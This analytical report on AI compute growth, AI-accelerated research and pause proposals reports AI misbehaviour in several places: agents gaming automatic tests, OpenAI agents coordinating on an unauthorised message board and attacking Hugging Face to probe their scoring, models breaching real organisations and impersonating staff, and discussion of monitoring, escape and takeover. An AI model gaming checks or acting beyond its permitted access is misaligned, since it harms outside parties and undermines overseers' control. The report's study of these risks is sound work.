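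According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. METR also notes that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. The benchmarks consist largely of tasks with clear answers, so gains in messier work may be smaller.

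Anthropic's August statement and METR's finding may be compatible, because METR's doubling includes all causes, while Anthropic was describing only the effect of AI. Lifland and colleagues estimate that by October AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is still less than double. However, Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

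Employees' estimates of their own productivity are much higher. Anthropic's staff told METR that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence. In a separate survey by METR (2026), technical workers said AI had made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

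Greater productivity also doesn't speed up progress by the same amount. Anthropic has said that AI would have to raise productivity roughly 40-fold, about ten times the increase it gave in early 2026, to double the overall pace. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that about fivefold would be enough, provided people really worked five times as fast. If progress is proportional to research effort and the two inputs have equal weights, Anthropic's figure corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.5, and Redwood's to about 0.75. Anthropic's figure therefore implies a much tighter compute bottleneck.

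If progress has sped up 1.7 times, Redwood's figure would mean that AI has made researchers only about three times as productive. That is more believable than 12 times, given how poorly people judge such effects. An earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report by METR (2026) criticised the company for relying on a small staff survey and for overlooking that progress could accelerate substantially before AI did all of the research.

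METR's finding does not establish that the loop sustains itself. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so better methods must have caused most of it. AI may therefore have doubled or tripled research effort. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a tripling would meet the condition only if it came from an improvement of about seven points on Epoch's index. Opus 4.8 was already 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and METR studied newer models.

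The newest improvements could be stronger than the average. If the reported doubling in productivity since Mythos 5 were real and carried over fully to research effort, it would meet the condition as long as the two models were less than about 4.5 points apart. The public cannot check this because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, but Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised the company's own analysis within weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

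METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in compute, data or methods that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, having changed its view several times during the assessment. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance, partly because the evidence depends on what companies choose to release. The most direct test would be to hold a developer's compute fixed and see whether its progress still accelerated, but compute at the leading developers grew throughout the period METR studied.

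## How more computing power could lead to systems people cannot control

More computing power can make AI systems more capable, allow more copies of them to run and give more people access to them. These changes don't amount to loss of control by themselves, so any argument that they lead to it also depends on a claim about what AI systems aim for or how well people supervise them.

Researchers call an AI system misaligned if it pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. Most of the worry is about agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by running programs, searching the internet and using other tools, often with nobody checking each step.

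### Capability ahead of safety methods

Developers have fairly reliable ways to use extra chips to make a model more capable, but no equally reliable way to use them to make a model that people can trust. If data centres open sooner, developers may therefore build systems that can do serious damage before anyone knows how to check those systems' goals. AI that speeds up AI research would leave even less time to work out how to do this.

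This argument depends on two assumptions, that training leaves some systems with aims nobody intended and that extra compute helps safety research less than capability research. There is some evidence for the first. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing automatic checks, which is not always the same as doing the task. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which agents exploited the tests in a controlled programming environment. More reinforcement learning gives a model more practice at passing checks, including by cheating, so compute has some connection with misalignment. But better checks would weaken that connection, and cheating on a test is very different from resisting human control.

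The second assumption is harder to support, because safety research and monitoring also use compute. When METR and Redwood Research investigated a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and unusually high limits on model use so that they could analyse the records quickly.

Routine monitoring need not take much chip time either. Language models read faster than they write because they can process the tokens they read in parallel. The theoretical timings in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* imply that a rack of 72 chips serving 870 users at once spends about twelve times as long on each token it writes as on each token it reads. A monitor as large as the agent could therefore read everything the agent wrote in about a twelfth of the chip time it took to write. The monitor would need much more chip time if it also had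 to read every file and web page that the agent had read.

A monitor only helps if it detects bad behaviour and someone acts on its warnings. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), OpenAI said the main lesson of the July attack was that "model security and safety must keep pace with rapidly advancing capabilities". But nobody has a measure of safety comparable to METR's time horizons for capabilities, so it is hard to tell whether safety is falling further behind.

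### How many copies one site could run

Copies of a trained model share the same strengths and flaws, work day and night, and can exchange messages much faster than people can. To estimate how many copies a one-gigawatt data centre could run, we need to know how much power each chip draws, how many tokens it produces per second and how many tokens a task takes.

At Goldman Sachs's figure of 3,600 watts per Rubin chip, one gigawatt would power about 278,000 chips. Epoch AI estimated that 3.4 million chips from Nvidia's previous generation, Blackwell, could produce 20 billion tokens a second running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, if each request contained 8,000 tokens for the model to read. If each request contained 128,000 tokens, the chips could produce only 500 million a second. In both cases, each user would receive at least 35 tokens a second.

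According to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. That is 800,000 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour day of such work.

| One-gigawatt site, 278,000 chips | Long requests | Short requests |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second, each chip | 147 | 5,900 |
| Tokens per second, whole site | 41 million | 1.6 billion |
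| Copies running at once | 1.2 million | 47 million |
| People needed to do the same work in eight-hour days | 0.44–4.4 million | 18–180 million |

Long requests better represent the work of agents, which have to keep track of files, instructions and earlier steps. Quartz (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found agentic coding uses 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chat and reasoning about code.

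The long-request column still needs two corrections. A Rubin chip can run about 2.2 times as many agents as the best Blackwell chip, according to Epoch AI figures in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). But Kimi K2.6 is smaller than the best models. GPT-5.5's price is 7.5 times Kimi's, and Epoch guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit while Kimi's price barely covers its costs. If so, GPT-5.5 costs about 3.75 times as much to run.

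With both corrections, the site could run about 700,000 copies of a model like GPT-5.5, which would do the work of 260,000 to 2.6 million people. This assumes the owner uses every chip to run agents and none for research or training. The estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. In one test, a Blackwell chip achieved only about half the throughput that Epoch's newer index predicted. Harder work may also take far more tokens. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests tens or hundreds of millions per working day. At 100 million tokens per day, the site would do the work of only about 20,000 people.

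Epoch's own method gives a higher result. Epoch estimated that 480,000 H100 equivalents could run about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Amazon's 1.1 GW site for Anthropic at New Carlisle has about 700,000 H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI, so at that ratio it could run about 10 million digital workers. The world average per gigawatt is higher, at up to 1.5 million H100 equivalents, based on the figures in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch's method relies partly on a comparison between tokens and the speed of human thought, and partly on ordinary ChatGPT use, which involves much shorter requests than agents' work.

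### Comparison with the "country of geniuses"

*Counting AGIs* quotes Amodei's original claim that the chips used to train a powerful model could run "millions of instances" of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Hundreds of thousands of copies on one site would come close to that number, but they would work far more slowly than he claimed. A copy that produces 35 tokens a second takes between 48 minutes and eight hours to do work that takes a person an hour.

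A million copies working at ten times human speed around the clock would do the work of 30 million people on eight-hour days. On the estimate above, that would take between 12 and about 120 one-gigawatt sites. The low end is close to the total capacity OpenAI forecasts for itself in 2027. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in January Amodei compared powerful AI to a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. Running 50 million copies would take more than 70 such sites, even at ordinary speed.

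Better software could quickly reduce these numbers. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. If running costs fell as fast, 12 to 120 sites would become one to nine after a year. The AI Futures Project forecast that, with large gains in efficiency, a leading company could run a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its compute by the end of 2027.

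Anthropic has reportedly run about 30,000 agents at once, about 4% of what the one-gigawatt site could run. But the supply of suitable chips is growing fast. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that the capacity to run agents grew by that factor between mid-2025 and mid-2026. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculate that chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's best models. They based this calculation on memory shipments, so the chips could come into use later if data centres are not ready.

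Running more copies of an AI model does not make each copy more competent. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that top its capabilities index, on its own staff's work. *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch's Phil Trammell also argues that even millions of AI researchers could be held back by the difficulty of dividing up work and recombining the results. A "country" of such agents would probably be much less effective than its headcount suggests. But it might not need to be good at every job to be dangerous, because developers can use automatic checks to train some of the skills that matter most, such as breaking into computers.

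Copies of an AI system would threaten human control only if many of them pursued the same unwanted aim and people missed it or responded too late. Having many copies makes human supervision harder, though it is not evidence that they share such an aim. At 35 tokens a second each, 700,000 copies would write about 2 trillion tokens a day. Reading it all would take more than 8 million people eight hours a day at 380 words a minute, Epoch's figure for the speed of human thought. In practice, other AI systems would have to do nearly all of the checking.

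### Pressure to deploy early

Idle chips lose money for their owner. Wachter and Wachter put the annual cost at 40% of the purchase price, so a month without revenue costs the owner of a $40 billion, one-gigawatt site about $1.3 billion. Lenders and landlords still expect to be paid, and running one more agent is cheap once the site exists, so the owner has a financial reason to release a risky product. The money already spent is not itself a reason, since the owner can't get it back either way.

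Agents are the product most likely to fill the new data centres. Goldman Sachs' *A generational infrastructure buildout might hinge on AI agents* considers a future in which people mainly use AI for chat. Five trillion queries would bring model providers around $27 billion a year, and if computing costs fell 1,000-fold over ten years, running the models could cost well below $1 billion a year. Cloud companies would then own far more equipment than anyone needed. The construction therefore makes commercial sense mainly if customers adopt systems that use much more compute. Agents use more partly because they work for longer on their own.

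Competition adds to this pressure to release early, because a firm that tests its model for another three months may lose customers to one that does not. The argument that early release is dangerous assumes that longer testing would have found a dangerous flaw and that the developer could then have fixed it. A developer can run an older model on its chips while it tests the new one, so safety testing doesn't have to leave a data centre idle.

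### Pinter's model of market discipline

Firms might build too much AI capacity even if none felt rushed. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, analyses this with a model of an economy in which AI agents sometimes misuse the compute that firms give them. The views are his own rather than the bank's.

In the model, there are many small, identical firms, and each owns an amount A of AI capacity. The firm's AI agent spends part of that capacity, a, on useful work and diverts the rest, b, to an unauthorised task, such as getting a good score on a test without solving the problem. The owner knows that the agent is interested in this score but cannot control how it divides the capacity. The agent chooses b to maximise:

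m × Π(A − b) + f(b)

Π is the firm's profit, which depends on useful work, and f(b) is the value of the score to the agent. Each additional unit of diversion adds less to the score than the last. The factor m is the share of profit that firms expect to keep after allowing for a disaster that could hit all of them at once. The probability of the disaster rises with X, the total capacity that agents divert across the economy:

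q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

m = 1 − q + ρq

Here ξ measures how sensitive the risk is to diversion, and ρ is the share of output that survives the disaster. Pinter also assumes that the disaster reduces profits but leaves the agent's score unchanged.

Market prices discourage the agents from diverting more compute. As diversion rises, firms have less use for workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining AI work more profitable, so each agent gives up more profit by diverting another unit of compute. However, the risk of disaster encourages diversion. Firms expect to keep less of their profit as diversion rises, so useful work becomes less attractive compared with the score.

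These two effects can produce more than one stable outcome. Pinter gives an example with ξ = 5 and ρ = 0.01, in which a disaster destroys 99% of output. The last column applies his formula to the diversion levels he reports.

| Outcome | Share of AI capacity diverted | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Low diversion | 3% | 14% |
| Unstable middle | 35% | 83% |
| High diversion | 87% | 99% |

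The same firms, agents and chips could end up in any of these rows, depending on what the agents expect one another to do. Even the best row has a 14% chance of near-total ruin, so the example illustrates a mechanism and is not a forecast.

An agent in the model can also be misaligned without acting on its misalignment. If the weight it places on the score is below a certain threshold, it may divert nothing, because useful work is worth more to it. That threshold falls as capacity grows, because the number of workers is fixed and extra AI capacity adds less and less to profit. With Pinter's values, doubling capacity lowers the threshold by about 43%. More compute can therefore lead agents to act on an aim they already had, but it does not create the aim.

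Pinter then lets owners choose how much capacity to install. Each owner buys until the last unit costs as much as the profit it is expected to bring. Owners anticipate how their own agents will divert capacity, and they account for their own exposure to a disaster. But each firm is too small to affect wages or the probability of a disaster, so no owner considers the effect of all of them expanding together.

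If all owners expand their capacity, wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and leads agents to divert more. The additional diversion makes disaster more likely, which encourages still more diversion and exposes everyone to a greater chance of loss. The return to society is therefore lower than the return to the owner. In Pinter's numerical example, the last unit of capacity costs 0.200 and is worth 0.200 to its owner but only 0.141 to society. Human welfare would be highest with 14% less capacity.

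The result resembles the standard economic account of pollution, in which a factory owner ignores most of the harm because it falls on others. The result holds for the single-sector economy when agents already divert some capacity and the feedback from risk is not too strong. The proof covers only a small coordinated cut in capacity, and in the example, cutting capacity below the best level makes people worse off.

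Adding a second sector can reverse the result. If one sector makes software, the other makes devices, and people want both together, more AI capacity in the device sector makes software relatively scarce. The price of software then rises, and software agents return to useful work. In Pinter's example, total diversion falls, and society would benefit from more investment in devices than the market provides. He also finds that if every firm spends more on checking its agents, wages rise, which offsets part of the benefit. Shifting a small amount of spending from capacity to checking can still make people better off.

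Pinter assumes the most disputed step in the argument for alarm, that agents have an interest of their own and owners cannot stop them from pursuing it. If owners could prevent diversion, private and social returns would be equal. Real AI spending is also concentrated in a few very large firms, which would bear more of the risk they create than the tiny firms in his model. The gap between private and social returns may therefore be smaller than in his example, although most of the harm from a worldwide disaster would still fall on other people.

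Pinter asked leading AI models to suggest realistic values. Their central estimates gave a single outcome with fairly little diversion, and shared risk barely increased that diversion, but their adverse scenarios gave much larger losses. Pinter calls the exercise exploratory. Language models have no special knowledge of these quantities, so Pinter's model is better evidence that a gap between private and social returns can exist than of how large it is now.

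### Dangerous capability in more hands

Compute also affects who can use a capability once someone has developed it. If the price of a given level of performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, a job that costs $1 million today will cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two. Epoch AI projects that the number of notable models trained above a high compute threshold will rise from around 30 at the start of 2027 to over 200 at the start of 2030.

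With more owners, the risk depends more on the least careful one. The argument assumes that at least one owner will remove a model's safeguards, fail to supervise it or deliberately give it a harmful goal, and that others cannot defend themselves with the same technology. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. But lower prices also help defenders. After the July attack, OpenAI gave the victim access to models to improve its security.

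The best models could become more expensive to use even as companies build more data centres. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand, judging by rough indicators, grows about tenfold. If so, people will use smaller models for ordinary work as the largest become more expensive. Developers of the largest models would then have some time to study a dangerous capability before it became cheap to use, though falling prices could make that time short.

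### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that 700 of these agents later took part in the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the test scored them. This fits the worry that AI systems will pursue a score instead of the intended task, but it is not evidence that the agents wanted power.

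The attack shows that large numbers of agents can coordinate without anyone planning it. At 700,000 copies per gigawatt, its 1,200 agents needed less than 2 MW, a very small share of the computing power now under construction. A larger data centre could run more agents in such an attack.

OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to break into computers, so attacking systems was part of their task, though attacking Hugging Face was not. The agents also found a previously unknown flaw in outside software that OpenAI was hosting. OpenAI said it would strengthen containment, monitoring and access controls, according to Lewis Silkin. Better isolation might have prevented this attack without changing what the agents were trying to achieve, so improving it would not show that later models were better aligned.

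Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that, in one misconfigured test, engineers gave a simulated company a fictional name that turned out to match a real internet domain, and the test environment had internet access. In the vast majority of runs, the models stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful they tried to get into the real domain without being told to. A model given the company's name may have mistaken the real domain for its target, so this is stronger evidence of careless permissions than of a hostile aim.

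The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem between 25 and 28 July. In 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges, it found 19 instances of agents taking unauthorised action on the live internet, according to its technical paper as quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). The actions targeted real people and organisations but failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm. One attempt could include several instances, so the share of attempts affected may be below 16%.

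Willison notes that the models' safety filters were off. AISI says that its own design choices contributed to the incident and that nobody can buy the models in the configurations it tested. Such tests remove a model's usual restrictions to reveal what it can do. They are good evidence of capability, but poor evidence of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

Such incidents continued after the developers promised improvements. In October, during an alignment evaluation, agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff in three incidents involving Trajectory Labs, an outside company. Epoch AI reports that the agents did not access any private data. Several organisations had made comparable mistakes within a few months, so it would be unwise to treat the July attack as one company's bad luck.

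None of these incidents led to a lasting loss of control. The agents ran on equipment that people could switch off, and an escaped copy of a large model would have trouble finding somewhere else to run. Epoch calculates that the parameters of Kimi K2.6 alone take up 500 GB of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. A copy would need data-centre chips whose owner did not notice or did not object. This protection is strong today but will weaken if smaller models become as capable or many more owners have suitable chips.

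Switching a system off also requires someone to know that it is misbehaving. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Shutting agents down may also become more expensive. If businesses come to rely on a site's agents to do the work of hundreds of thousands of people, an operator who receives an ambiguous warning will have a strong reason to investigate for a few more hours first.

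## Whether slowing construction would lower the risk, and at what cost

Governments and companies can slow AI at three points. They can limit the construction of data centres, which reduces the compute that developers will have in later years. They can limit training, which stops developers from using the chips they already have to make stronger models. Or they can limit deployment by restricting who may use a finished model and for what.

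Limiting one use of AI chips can increase another. OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers in 2025, so a rule that kept its newest models off the market would free chips for research. The rule would also reduce the revenue that pays for new data centres.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in 2026. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, and it delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. In September, OpenAI announced a pause in "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported.

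Anthropic has delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company first wants to protect its models' parameters better and bring their behaviour closer to what it intends, and it will wait longer if that work is unfinished in January. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that no safety incident had caused the delay.

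Construction of American data centres continued throughout. Work on Anthropic's building in West Virginia began in October, shortly before the company postponed its own training run.

These pauses were narrow, and some will probably delay dangerous systems very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's smaller research projects are continuing, and such experiments produce better methods.

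Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model to make the next one more capable, though it may use it for safety research. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland's estimates assume that the rule applies throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research.

| Waiting period | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
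|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

A short waiting period slows progress more than a longer delay to one training run because it affects every cycle of the feedback loop. The figures are medians of wide distributions, and they come from a model in which that loop is strong. If AI contributes less to research than Lifland believes, a waiting period would slow progress less.

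### How soon a construction limit would take effect

A halt to construction would leave existing chips running. If the five leading developers all divide their chips as OpenAI does, their research uses roughly a fifth of the world's AI compute. They could therefore increase research compute about fivefold without new chips if they took over everyone else's chips and stopped serving their own customers. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, so even this extreme case would replace only about a year of normal growth.

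The economist Raghuram Rajan, a former head of India's central bank, argued for a pause in data-centre construction in a commentary that appeared in November as Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* and in German as Tageblatt's *Was für eine Atempause beim Bau von Rechenzentren spricht* (2026). If compute for paying customers becomes scarce, he writes, investors will force companies to use less of it to develop models. That is plausible for a developer that needs revenue soon, but one that expects a decisive advantage from its next model might cut customers off instead. Rajan describes the belief in such an advantage as common.

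The longer-term effect depends on how far AI researchers can make up for missing compute. A long halt would slow progress greatly if they cannot, but if they can, progress would continue and might even accelerate. A construction limit is therefore least useful against an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, which is what many of the people most worried about AI fear most.

### Compute overhang

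A compute overhang is computing power already in place that would allow a sudden jump in capability once development resumes or methods improve. A training pause creates one if firms keep installing chips. When the pause ends, developers can immediately start much larger training runs than they could have run before it.

Sam Altman used this idea in OpenAI's February 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond*, where he wrote that many at the company thought it safest to reach AGI soon and then progress slowly. Starting early would leave less of an overhang, and slow progress would give people time to learn from each system. A year later, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was trying to raise trillions of dollars to expand chip production. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued that these plans undercut OpenAI's safety argument, since so many new chips would recreate the overhang that an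 early start was supposed to avoid.

The overhang argument also assumes that firms would keep buying chips during a pause. They buy chips partly because they expect better models, so a ban on training would give them less reason to invest. Wachter and Wachter's formula gives a rough estimate of this effect. If a firm believes that AI has already made its equipment 1.9 times as productive and sees an even chance of another such gain, it wants 2.7 times as much equipment as before. If a training ban removed the chance of a second gain, it would want only 1.9 times as much, or 30% less. With a quarter of its equipment wearing out each year, the firm could fall to that level in about 15 months if it bought nothing.

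The size of the overhang a pause creates therefore depends on how long investors expect the pause to last. If they expected a ban to last ten years, there might be fewer chips at the end than at the beginning. A pause of a few weeks gives nobody a reason to cancel a data centre, and construction continued through the pauses of 2026.

### What a pause does in Gan's model

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives the most detailed account of how growing compute affects a pause. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over that period. The chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, is:

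λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is the danger of having a system of that capability in use. The second is the danger of advancing to a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. In that term, k(F) is the danger per unit of capability gained and dF/dt is the speed of the advance. S is accumulated safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. A pause stops the second danger but not the first, because people keep using the existing systems.

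At full speed the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% probability of ending in catastrophe. Gan took both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so the 75% is an assumption. The benefit of delay is largely assumed too. A year of safety research adds about 1.03 to S, which multiplies the danger at every later level of capability by 0.36. Gan chose that rate so that a 12-month pause would lower the probability of catastrophe to about 40%, another figure from the same example. The model can therefore show what follows from these guesses, but not how dangerous AI is or how much a year of safety research helps.

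Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months whether or not anyone is training models, so it grows 16-fold in 24 months. He also assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research capacity grows fourfold. The table applies his equations to a pause at the start of the period.

| Length of pause | Compute at restart | Research capacity at restart | Time from restart to F = 1 | Net delay |
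|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1x | 1x | 18.0 months | – |
| 12 months | 4x | 2x | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 16x | 4x | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 64x | 8x | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |

In this model, a two-year pause in training would delay the most capable systems by only about one year if construction continued, because developers would restart with many more chips. If construction also stopped for those two years and then resumed at its old pace, the delay would be the full two years. With safety research continuing at its usual rate, the danger at the end of the period would fall to about 13% of its original level, compared with 34% if construction had continued.

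Two of Gan's assumptions affect this result in opposite directions. In the model, safety knowledge depends on the share of compute that goes to safety research rather than the amount, so having fewer chips does not slow it. This makes a construction limit look better than it should, since real safety researchers also need chips. But the model also assumes that a fast advance is no more dangerous than a slow one over the same distance, except that it leaves less time to learn. People who worry about overhang usually fear the sudden jump itself, and the model leaves out that danger.

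Developers could also make better use of the pause by moving all their research chips to safety work. In Gan's calibration, they would then accumulate safety knowledge about 2.2 times as fast, which would more than offset the extra compute available when the pause ends.

### Why the example agreement lasts 18.9 months

Gan then asks how long two rival countries could keep an agreement to pause. In his example, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. About 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap narrows.

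While both countries stop advancing, the gap between them stays the same. But the follower's compute keeps growing, so the later it began a secret programme, the faster it would close the gap. The leader would have to discover the programme and restart its own before the follower caught up.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for keeping the agreement, 3.2 for cheating undetected and 1.0 for an open race, which is also what a cheat gets if caught. Cheating is not worth the risk if the chance of being caught is at least:

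(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 0.32

In Gan's model, each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it will not pay more than that for monitoring. At the price Gan assumes, spending that much on inspections gives a 32% chance of detection within 6.89 months. If the follower could catch up in less time than that, the inspections needed to deter it would cost more than the agreement is worth.

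| Month of the pause | Time for a secret programme to catch up | Net payoff from the agreement | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 | No |

Catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. Beyond that point, neither country would willingly pay for enough inspection.

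The precise date means little because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration. Halving that cost extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out any agreement from the start. If each country also verifies that the other is doing matching safety research, the agreement lasts until month 25.5. A 32% chance of detection would reassure few governments, because 68% of attempts to cheat would go undetected.

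Gan bases the 18.9-month figure on milder risks than the 75% in his own scenario: 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if they race. With the scenario's risks, a race at the start would be so dangerous that the leader would rather tolerate cheating than restart development, so its threat to restart would deter nobody. Safety research makes a race survivable after about six months, and the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the agreement lasts about three days at the original price of monitoring.

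The dependence of the agreement's duration on compute growth is more robust. If compute doubled every three months, the agreement would last only until month 10.9. Gan also gives a formula for two equally advanced countries, in which a secret programme becomes decisive once it has made 12 months' worth of normal progress. Under it, their agreement would last 12.4 months if compute doubled every six months and about 22 months if it doubled every year, and would never expire if compute stopped growing.

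Gan's six-month doubling is also faster than the recent growth of the world's AI compute, which tripled in 2025. His model also assumes that even a temporary lead is valuable. In his calibration, a follower that cheats and overtakes the paused leader still reaches the final milestone second.

### What the proposals would stop, and why

The broadest proposed limit on construction in the United States is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", and any site above 20 MW whose equipment has the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI chips. At Goldman Sachs's prices, a 20 MW site would have about 5,600 Rubin chips and cost about $800 million.

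Construction of such sites could not begin or "proceed", so the bill would also stop work on data centres now being built. Owners could not upgrade existing ones either. The bill does not define an upgrade, but if upgrading includes replacing old chips with new ones, American AI compute would soon stop growing. Most local moratoria stop only new applications, so they restrict construction far less. However, the bill does not limit what developers may train on the chips they already have.

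The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws on a long list of subjects and expressly ended it. One of these laws, which addresses the danger of AI itself, would require the federal government to approve AI products before their release, partly to ensure that they do not threaten "the future of humanity". The others would require companies to share AI's gains with workers, and would bar new data centres from raising electricity bills, harming the environment or receiving subsidies. New data centres would also have to win local consent and create union jobs.

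The bill's findings include Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. But the quarterly reports it requires would cover water, noise, emissions and wages, and would not have to cover how much training takes place at a site or what the resulting models can do. Sanders and his co-sponsor, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, also gave mixed reasons for the bill. According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the bill would slow AI "to give democracy a chance to catch up", while Ocasio-Cortez mentioned surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills as well as existential harm.

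These objections have different remedies. A company can meet the objection about bills by paying for its own power plant and grid connection, and the objection about water by cooling its chips another way. Neither step changes how many chips it installs. Most of the Democratic winners in November campaigned on making data centres pay for grid costs, so their election is weak evidence about whether voters want to slow AI on safety grounds.

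Proposals motivated by the danger of AI would mostly limit training or the use of models in research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from superintelligence, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the compute used in training runs, ban some AI research and track chips to check that members complied.

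The AI Futures Project's Plan A also relies on an agreement between the two countries. In Gan's summary, they agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of the best human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors count chips, and developers train models only in audited data centres. If compute doubled every six months, it would grow about a thousandfold during the five-year pause. Such a pause would therefore need very cheap monitoring or much slower construction.

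AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses starting with rules in one country, because an international agreement may come too late. Lifland goes further and wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes slowing AI progress without halting training. He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, companies in democracies to agree limits on the pace of progress, and governments then to seek agreement with authoritarian states. He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about controlling powerful models from the weak ones they had. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

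| Proposal | What it limits | Main stated reasons | When the limit ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Senate bill | Building and upgrading AI data centres | Catastrophe, jobs, bills, environment, local control | When laws address all of these |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Large training runs and some research | Human extinction and other catastrophes | When development no longer carries these risks |
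| Plan A | Frontier development | Avoiding a race to superintelligence | In 2040 |
| Amodei's plan | The pace at which models become more capable | Giving safety work time to keep up | No fixed date |
| Rajan's commentary | New data centres | Time for regulation and for protecting jobs | No fixed date |

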